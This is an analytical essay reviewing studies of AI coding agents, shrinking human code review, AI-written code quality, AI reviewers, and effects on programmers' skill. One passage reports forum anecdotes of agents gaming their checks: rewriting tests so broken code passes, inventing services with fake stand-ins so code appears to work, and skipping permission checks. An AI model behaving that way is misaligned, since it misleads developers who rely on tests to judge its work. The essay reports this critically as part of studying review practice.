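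He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix what they had merged. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request than within a week of merging another kind. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, because they were busier in general. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

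This test is coarse because the researchers couldn't see which files each fix changed. After nearly half of all pull requests, someone opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, so most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the original change.

Less reassuringly, bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6 in the same model that gives 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that the added work was real. But the extra fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones that agents had introduced, and the data did not include the company's issue tracker, which might have distinguished the two. Agents also write tidier titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.

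The study finds evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage. Its measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that has become harder to change.

### A vendor's much worse numbers

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells a platform that collects data on software teams. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, and incidents per merged pull request were 242.7% higher. An incident is a failure in a running service, such as a checkout that stops working.

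The 31.3% increase is relative. Faros doesn't publish the starting share, but if 10% of pull requests had been merged without review before, about 13% would have been afterwards. The change may be smaller, because merged pull requests per developer also rose, by 16.2%. If the 31.3% refers to a count, the share rose by only about 13%, from 10% to 11.3% in the same example. Faros also counts a review by an AI agent as a review, so its figure leaves out the most common change at the company that He and colleagues studied, where automated review replaced human review.

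The reported 242.7% rise in incidents per merged pull request is harder to believe. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose 57.9% and merged pull requests rose 16.2%, which would put incidents per pull request up about 36%. For the ratio to rise 242.7%, the number of merged pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. The figures may come from different sets of teams, or a few extreme cases may dominate the average. For example, if one small team went from one incident per hundred changes to ten, an increase of 900%, while three large teams stayed the same, the average increase across the four would be 225%, though the company's overall rate would barely change. Faros also says that the probability of an incident for each merged pull request more than tripled, but the ratio doesn't show that, because one bad change can cause several incidents and some incidents have nothing to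 do with a code change.

Faros's bug counts are more consistent. Bugs per pull request rose 28.7%, which fits reasonably well with the 54% rise in bugs per developer. But pull requests got 51.3% larger, so by rough arithmetic bugs per changed line fell about 15%. Faros says it plans to examine whether larger changes explain the decline in quality. If they do, customers still encounter more bugs, but the remedy might be smaller changes rather than more review.

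Faros has an interest in alarming results, since its report recommends measuring these things and offers its own product to do some of the measuring. It published only statistically significant results, which tends to favour large ones. Still, it reports some good news, including 66% more large projects completed per developer, and it advises companies against simply adding reviewers.

### Why the two sources disagree on quality

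Faros measured different things from He and colleagues. Suppose the payment retry goes live and charges some customers twice. Complaints come in three weeks later, and a colleague adds a check that blocks the second charge. Nobody reverts the original change, and its author doesn't open a fix within fourteen days, the longest period He and colleagues examined. Their follow-up measures would miss the problem, while Faros would count a bug and probably an incident.

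Faros also has no comparison group of teams that went without AI over the same period. A team's quarters of highest AI use are nearly always its most recent ones, so Faros attributes to AI whatever else happened to the team in two years, such as growth in customers or better recording of incidents. The study by He and colleagues did have a group of developers who went without AI, although almost no one was left in it by the end.

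The companies' outcomes may also have differed because they used AI reviewers to different extents. AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in Faros' sample, compared with about 84% at the single company by April 2026. If AI reviewers catch a fair share of defects, losing human review could do little harm where they check most changes but much more where they check only a quarter, though neither source tests this.

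The single-company study is the stronger of the two, but its reassuring results cover only failures that quickly lead to reverts or fixes. The direction of Faros' findings on bugs is credible, but I would not rely on the 242.7% figure.

### Review load at Meta and output at Microsoft

Meta has also seen more code and slower review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in the average change merged by a person rose 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both figures apply to the same developers, each produced about three times as many lines as the year before. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the percentages. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

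Meta responded by sorting changes by risk. Its system, RADAR, first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A statistical model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores can qualify when a person is the author. The author can then merge the change immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the change passes a stricter check, the later review can be waived too.

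For some automated clean-up jobs with a good record, the safest half of changes go into the codebase without human review unless somebody objects during a short delay. These changes come closest to being unreviewed in the strict sense, because there may be no human author who could have read the code.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues found fewer reverts and incidents among the merged changes than among other changes, as one would expect, since the system picked them for being safe. They report a 35% cut in review time. They also claim that RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean a speed-up.

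RADAR is closer to calibrated trust than anything in the single-company study, because the employer decides which changes may skip review and blocks jobs that have caused trouble. An engineer gains nothing by pretending to trust the agent, but she may still gain by submitting her own change without reading it, since RADAR checks the code but doesn't check whether she read it.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) measured output at Microsoft during the company's rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. The researchers took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used either. Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (uncertainty range 14.5%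 to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, which supports the method.

The 24% gain at Microsoft is smaller than the 1.5 times at the company with the target, but Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those contributed. The figure doesn't measure quality, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues write that they may have missed drawbacks such as added complexity. They call the effect on quality the pressing open question. They don't report who reviewed the additional changes, or whether anyone did. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

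### Public projects

Open-source software has a public review history, so outside researchers have been able to check whether human review is declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human review was less common where there was more evidence of automation. Reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, for both AI-written and other code. Longer changes may explain part of this drop, since a reviewer who leaves three comments on 200 lines instead of 100 halves the rate without being less careful.

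*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had visible human involvement.

Two details make the number less dramatic. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't identify silent approvals. Under that rule, human review at the company with the doubling target would appear to be 21% instead of 68%. And when they compared pull requests within the same projects, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. Projects that get little review seem to get little whoever writes the code. A study by He and colleagues found the same within one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from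 Automated AI Research* reports a gap between AI-written and other code, but it also disappears once the analysis weights the results by contributor.

About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in those projects were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of the human comments on people's pull requests. Someone can take part in a review by writing "fix the failing test" without reading the code.

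Reviewers may also relax as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not getting more lenient in general.

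Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, since a reviewer who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who reads every line will also find less to comment on when the code is better, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025 that may have improved their code. Still, approval rose more with the number of agents' changes a person had reviewed than with the date, so better agents probably aren't the whole explanation. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate complacency from calibrated trust.

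### What no log records

All of these records concern peer review, so they don't show whether engineers read the code their own agents wrote before submitting it, which is the habit the performance criteria are most likely to affect.

In April 2026, about 21% of pull requests at the company with the doubling target had a written comment from a human reviewer, which is fair evidence that someone had read at least part of the code. For the other 79%, the records don't show whether the author and a reviewer checked the code carefully without leaving a comment or nobody looked at it, so the unreviewed share could be anywhere from zero to 79%. Before the target, about 61% of pull requests had no such comment, but people had written most of that code themselves.

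Careless authors also make peer review worse. In Murphy-Hill's study, the burden they added left reviewers tired and led to shallow or missed reviews.

In data from He and colleagues, a developer's AI-authored pull requests after the target took about 3% less time from first commit to submission than her other pull requests of similar size in the same month. This is weak evidence that developers still read their code, since the drop might have been larger if they had stopped. The evidence is weak because an agent may be working during that time, and an engineer may do her reading before the first commit.

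Employers could find out more from code editors, which can log which files an engineer opened and for how long. Some companies already collect data in that much detail. However, an engineer may open a file without reading it, and if managers used these times in performance reviews, engineers would soon learn to leave files open while they did something else. A better test would be to ask engineers to explain what the code does in a random sample of their merged changes, with no effect on their ratings.

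## Studies of the quality of AI-written code

Skipping review does harm only when the code contains a fault that a reviewer would have caught. Many studies have counted faults in AI-written code, but researchers rarely know whether anyone reviewed the code before it was merged. The evidence is therefore better on how many faults the code contains than on how many review would prevent.

### Complexity and technical debt in public projects

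*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified adopters by the configuration files that some Cursor users store with their code, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that never adopted it. It compared how the two groups changed over time, the method that Hao He later used at the company with the doubling target.

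Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, produced 30% more warnings, and the increase lasted. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the logic is to follow, rose 42% and also remained higher.

Most of this happened because the projects grew. In a second model that controlled for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. People who maintain such a project still have to deal with the full 42% increase. But a reviewer looking at one change at a time would have seen code only slightly more complex than before, and might reasonably have approved all of it.

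Complexity also slowed the projects. In the model, doubling complexity cut the number of lines added later by about 65%. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, so He and his colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

The study did not measure review. The median adopter had three contributors, 209 commits and only 18 pull requests in its whole history, so much of the code probably went in without peer review. The matched projects presumably worked similarly, so the 42% reflects adopting Cursor rather than a lack of review.

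Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined individual commits instead of whole projects. From 6,299 public projects, they collected 302,579 commits marked as made with one of five AI assistants, and ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues found, 89% were code smells, such as unused variables or error handling that hides every failure. These make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it.

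At the time of the study, 22.7% of the issues were still in the projects' latest versions. The figure was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. Developers may fix most issues early and never fix the rest, since a steady pace of fixes would have left far fewer of the old issues. The comparison is rough because the older commits came from earlier tools.

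Serious issues were much rarer than issues overall. About 0.5% of the commits (1,650) introduced a correctness issue, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, and 1.7% introduced a security issue. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

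Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so nobody can be sure which commits people wrote alone. The 22.7% might therefore be better or worse than the figure for human code.

The study is also weak evidence for human review, because programs found all of these issues. In one case, the agent Devin passed along a variable it had never defined, and a maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later. A team that ran the same analysis on each pull request could have stopped the bug at once without anyone reading the code. People would still have to decide which of the many warnings matter.

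Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, found a similar mixture of new issues in 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most were code smells, while bugs were fewer but often severe. They conclude that a merge doesn't reliably indicate quality, though the same is presumably true of code written by people.

### How long agents' code lasts

Other researchers measure churn, the rewriting or deletion of code soon after someone adds it, and their results conflict. A study by Popescu and colleagues checked commits by five agents and by people after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits were slightly more likely to still have all their lines. Other studies found that agents' code lasts about as long as people's, or longer.

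*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether these disagreements come from the agents or from the methods. The study followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, about half by agents and half by people, and analysed them in 88 ways.

For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the result hardly depended on the method. In the main design of the team's earlier study of the same code, developers were about 24% less likely at any given moment to change a supervised agent's line than a person's line in the same project. For Devin, which works on its own, the result depended heavily on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's, but only three did once they accounted for lines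 in the same project tending to change together.

The choice of which files to count can have a large effect on the results. About a third of the human lines were in third-party code copied into the project or in program-generated files, compared with less than 4% of the agents' lines. A single update replaces such files entirely. The share of human lines that later changed was 30% without these files and 50% with them.

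Human oversight may not explain the gap between supervised agents and Devin. They worked at different times, and among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025, Devin's lines of code also lasted longer than people's. And people can supervise an agent without reading its code.

How long code survives is a doubtful measure of its quality. Bad code can last for years if nobody uses the feature, and a shop may have to change good code soon after writing it to accept a new card. *Agentic Much?* (2026) adds that some churn comes from quick prototypes that were useful because developers could throw them away.

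Counts of later repairs come closer to measuring defects. Rahman and colleagues describe two such studies. In one, by Xia and Miller, developers changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but changed them to fix defects at a 49% higher rate. In the other, the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. The two studies suggest that agents' code had somewhat more defects. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated the first study's design on their own data, the result depended on how they distinguished fixes from other changes.

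Other evidence favours AI agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 agent-written pull requests with a matched set written by people. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. The odds of containing a security smell, such as a password written into the code, were 37% lower for agents' code than for human code.

AI agents may have had easier work than people, in which case comparisons of their code partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that only 9.1% of agents' pull requests changed the complexity of the code, compared with 23.3% of people's.

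In *Will It Survive?* (2026), a file's size and recent history predicted later changes better than the content of the new code did. Reviewers with limited time might therefore do better to start with files that change often than to choose files by whether a person or an AI wrote the latest version.

### Experiments on maintainability and security

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of unequal tasks. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant was harder for other developers to change later without AI. It found no clear benefit or harm, and one subgroup's code may have been of slightly higher quality.

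This finding is evidence against the idea that AI-written code is inherently harder to maintain, but it doesn't show that leaving code unread is harmless. The experiment tested assistants that developers worked alongside, not agents that submit finished changes. The results apply to individual files, not to a system that agents have extended for a year without anyone reading the code. The paper includes the caveat that current assistants are far more capable than the ones tested.

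Many people still cite a 2023 security experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 students and professionals did programming tasks with or without an early OpenAI model. Those with the model wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Two other early experiments had different results. In one, students with AI help produced at most 10% more security bugs than those without. In the other, people who used Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems.

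Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test for *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They asked 159 developers, recruited through a freelancing site, to build part of a web application with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All of them knew to pay attention to security.

The researchers gave each of the 138 working solutions one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences were not statistically significant. The table gives the share of working solutions that had each weakness.

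| Weakness | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| Database runs a user's input as a command (SQL injection) | 21% | 10.5% |
| Page runs a script that an attacker has entered | 79% | 75.5% |
| No proper check of what users enter | 83% | 84% |
| Another website can trigger actions in a user's name | 96% | 94.5% |

Gemini seems to have helped with tasks that have a standard solution, such as storing passwords. It made almost no difference to protections that a developer has to think of unprompted. Across all participants, more experienced programmers did somewhat better, but nearly every solution needed further review, whether or not AI helped write it.

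*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) relays a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. That is a bad result, but in Jost and colleagues' experiment 96% of the people working without AI left at least one serious security hole, so a failure rate without a control group does little to show whether AI made the code less secure.

AI may also change when engineers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. They tended to consider security when they reviewed the code, whereas programmers have traditionally done so while writing it. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but if it is common, an engineer who merges her agent's code unread skips the first security check the code would have had.

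### Code with and without human review

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of human-reviewed AI-written code with similar unreviewed code. The studies above count defects in AI-written code, but they don't show how many a reviewer would have removed. If reviewers miss the same defects as the tests, review doesn't improve the code.

The analyses of company records also didn't compare changes that people had read with changes they hadn't. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of reverts while review declined. Faros reported more incidents per change.

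Even a company that knew exactly who had read what could easily misjudge the effect of review, because sensible engineers read the riskiest code. Suppose an online shop merges 100 payment changes, ten of them faulty, and 100 label changes, one of them faulty. Its engineers read all the payment changes, catch half of the faults, and read none of the label changes. Five faults get through in the reviewed code and one in the unreviewed code, so review looks harmful even though it prevented five faults that would have cost the shop money. A company can also overestimate the benefit of review. If careful engineers both read more code and give their agents better instructions, the company will credit review for the effect of the instructions.

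An employer could avoid both errors by choosing at random which agent-written changes a person reads. Suppose 2% of changes contain a fault that has passed the tests and automated review, readers catch half of these, and all the rest are discovered within a few months. About 2,300 changes in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. Engineers at the company with the doubling target now submit more than that in a month. The trial would still be worth running if it left out payment code.

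### Bugs that people and AI reviewers catch

The evidence is better on which bugs human and AI reviewers each find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 cases from real bugs in 98 public projects. In half the cases, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, and in the rest, the bug had got past review and was fixed later. They then gave AI reviewers each original change without telling them it contained a bug.

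The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that had slipped past them. Applied to 100 bugs, the results look like this:

| | AI reviewer found it | AI reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers had found it | 40 | 10 |
| Human reviewers had missed it | 32 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues fixed the human score at 50 by taking equal numbers of bugs that people had found and bugs that people had missed, so the table doesn't show that the AI beat people 72–50. The AI reviewer found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed, which is a strong reason to use one. But people had found ten of the 28 bugs that the AI missed, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with AI would miss some bugs that people catch.

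If both reviewed every change and neither influenced the other, they would catch 82 of the 100. That may be optimistic. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers focused on the code the AI had flagged and found more minor problems, but they found no additional serious ones and saved no time.

The test also doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and only one had to match the known bug. Some of the others may have been real problems, but somebody has to read them all to find out. Each review took ten minutes and cost about $3, far less than an hour of an engineer's time. A prompt that asked for more thorough exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money. Teams of several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

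The odds of catching a maintainability problem were 2.7 times as high for human reviewers as for AI reviewers, while AI reviewers did better on severe bugs and on reliability. The growing complexity in the Cursor result is a maintainability problem. If a project's main trouble is code that keeps getting harder to follow, people may still be the better reviewers, provided they look beyond individual changes.

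Most of the changes in the test date from before agents became common, so the test measures how well reviewers find bugs in general, not how well they find them in AI-written code. An AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs in that code as the AI that wrote it.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by AI reviewers. The AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. Of 383 rejected AI suggestions the researchers examined, 29% were wrong, 24% had prompted the developer to fix the problem in another way, and 16% were unnecessary. Developers may also have rejected more AI suggestions because a program is easier to ignore than a colleague.

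Adoption of a reviewer's suggestions doesn't measure bugs caught, and AI and human reviewers commented on different things. More than 95% of AI comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. A question like that may prevent a defect without producing a suggestion to adopt.

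There is little evidence on how people review agents' code, and some of it comes from the same study. The reviewer's first round of comments led directly to a change in the merged code in 17.5% of conversations about agents' code, compared with 47.6% when a person had written the code. The lower figure may understate what such reviews achieve, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code went on after the first round and could still end in a change. Zhong and colleagues also count a comment as having no effect if the project never merges the pull request, even though turning down a bad change is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do.

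*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people should stop reviewing agents' code. It says human review loses the speed that agents provide and gives "no genuine assurance", because reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. The silent approvals at the company with the doubling target suggest that this is often true, but the claim is too strong in general, since people caught ten in every 100 bugs that the best AI reviewer missed. Whether catching those ten justifies human review depends on how serious they are, such as whether they affect labels or payments.

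### Defects that tests and automated review miss

Tests can check only what someone thought to ask for, and an agent can also tamper with them. In forum posts that Baltes and colleagues collected in 2025, developers described agents that changed a test so that broken code would pass. One agent invented outside services and then wrote stand-ins for them, so that its code appeared to work with them. Another made a program stop processing requests early, which skipped most of the user permission checks. These are anecdotes from annoyed people, and newer agents may do such things less often, but someone who saw only that the tests passed couldn't tell whether an agent had done any of them.

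Automated review is worst at catching bugs that can't be recognized from the changed lines alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with bugs planted in short Python functions. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step too soon. When a bug broke an unstated business rule, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five AI reviews criticized something else and declared the function correct.

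Yang and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. AI reviewers' odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. They also did up to 25.5% worse on 800 cases from one large company's private code than on public projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had seen the public projects in training.

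The reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of work. They sometimes accepted a misleading description or comment as accurate. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

The double charge from the payment retry fits this pattern closely, because spotting it depends on knowing how the bank behaves when a connection drops. An engineer who has never worked with payments may be no better at spotting it than the AI reviewer. Once a colleague who does know writes down the rule that no order may be charged twice, tests and AI reviewers can check for it. For defects of this kind, ten minutes from someone with the relevant knowledge before the agent starts may help more than an hour from anyone else afterwards.

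### Results from older models

Nearly all of this evidence is about tools that engineers have since replaced. The projects in the Cursor study had adopted Cursor by March 2025. The pull requests that Rahman and colleagues followed date from before August 2025, and the review conversations end in November 2025. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 but also include commits from the beginning of 2024.

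AI code review has improved quickly since then. On the public part of the test by Yang and colleagues, the highest share of bugs caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July.

This lowers the value of human review. In the earlier example, where 5% of changes had a defect that the automatic checks had missed, an hour of human review was worth $500 to the firm and cost $120. If the firm's AI reviewer improved as much as the best models did in those five months, that hour would be worth about $270. Human review would stop paying for itself once the AI reviewer missed only about one bug in eight. Some public projects may be close to that point, though companies with large private codebases are probably further from it.

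However, some old results are not too pessimistic, even for better agents. Engineers give these agents larger jobs, and AI reviewers miss the most in large changes. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per line but writes four times as many lines makes twice as many mistakes. The 42% rise in complexity came mainly from projects getting bigger, and today's agents can expand a project much faster than Cursor could in 2024.

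## Experiments on skill and understanding

As automated review improves, catching defects becomes a weaker reason for people to read code. But engineers also learn from reading code, and the formula in the first section leaves that out. If engineers accept an agent's code unread, newcomers may never learn to judge it, experienced engineers may lose that skill through lack of practice, and teams may no longer understand how their own software works. Most of the experiments concern newcomers, and there is much less evidence on experienced engineers and teams.

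### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for a slow operation to finish. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

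The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* gives the AI users' scores as "17 percent lower", by which it means percentage points. In relative terms, they scored about a quarter lower. The 17-point gap may be slightly overstated, because Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or 15.4 percentage points.

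Either figure is a large effect for half an hour's work. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, though all of them completed the second task and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

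The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance and show it only in a chart, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible cause of the large gap on debugging is that the typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one. Engineers also need to be good at debugging when an agent's payment code charges someone twice.

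The participants were new to Trio, and Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. At every level of experience, people without AI did better on average. Each participant received a flat $150 and had no particular reason to remember Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as they could, so the trial was more like work under a speed target than a training course.

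### Handing over the work or asking about it

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
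| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who handed the work to the AI assistant scored far below those who used it to understand the work. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. One AI user wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and admitted skimming the introduction to Trio.

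Performance criteria that reward speed would benefit the people who handed everything to the AI, since they finished fastest. Suppose two engineers at the online shop need Trio for the checkout. One has the AI write the code and submits it after 19.5 minutes. Her colleague generates the same code, spends another 4.5 minutes asking why it works, and submits it after 24. In a six-hour day she could finish 18 such tasks and her colleague 15, so a manager who counts merged changes would rate her higher, although people who worked her way scored 39% on the quiz and those who worked like her colleague scored 86%. She would also rank higher on Yegge's ladder, since engineers climb it by handing over more work. People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took the longest and learned the least, but they would probably rank highest on a token count because they made between 5 and 15 requests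 each.

However, these comparisons are much weaker evidence than the trial's main result. The assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how to use it. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask good questions about it and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway, while someone who was lost had more reason to paste in error messages. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish a causal link.

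An experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same limitation. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again, and those who had asked for help did worse in the final part. Participants also asked for help more often when it cost them less. An employer who rewards AI use in effect gives engineers another reason to ask for help.

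Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to randomising the handover itself. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some got an agent that edited their code directly. The others got a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. The overall gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, though it did not hold for questions about how changing the code would change the page.

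The agent showed these students each edit to accept or reject, so they could have reviewed every one. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they too had chosen to work that way.

All the students then extended their pages with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse. This adjusted result is less reliable than the simple comparison because the agent had produced the better starting code.

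Students with stronger backgrounds understood their code better in both groups. But among agent users, weaker students submitted work as accurate as the stronger students', so a manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told who understood the code. Something similar may happen in companies, since He and colleagues found that AI raised output by similar proportions among junior and senior engineers at the company with the doubling target.

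### How well people know code they have just produced

A slightly larger experiment found a smaller loss. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two programming tasks each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. The median score for completeness was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. Participants then answered questions about their code, which they could look at while they answered. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the participants' experience, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1 to 11).

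Martin-Lopez and colleagues call this a loss of "code ownership", though they measured only what people understood just after finishing. The loss may even be worthwhile, since someone who can explain seven eighths of a program that is 84% finished probably understands more working code than someone who can explain all of a program that is 35% finished. In a payment system, though, the eighth they can't explain may contain a bug that charges customers twice.

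The loss of understanding was largest on the task where AI helped most, which was writing tests for an existing program. Master's students answered 93% of the questions correctly on average without AI and 55% with it. Only about a dozen students did this task, but the result is worrying because teams that skip review rely on tests instead. One question was what kinds of problems could go undetected if a certain test were missing, and an engineer who can't answer that has little basis for trusting her tests.

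Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find errors, which is closer to what reviewers do. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of code by hand and produced another with an AI chatbot, then searched for planted errors in both and in a third piece they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

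These percentages are rough values for d, the chance that a reader spots a defect. People who had prompted for the code were better at checking it than people who had never seen it, which supports author review, since most peer reviewers are in the second group. But an engineer who gives an agent a whole task and first sees the code an hour later may also be closer to the second group, and nine participants said that generated code usually feels unfamiliar to them. All the percentages are surely higher than they would be in real reviews, because the participants knew that each short piece of code contained errors.

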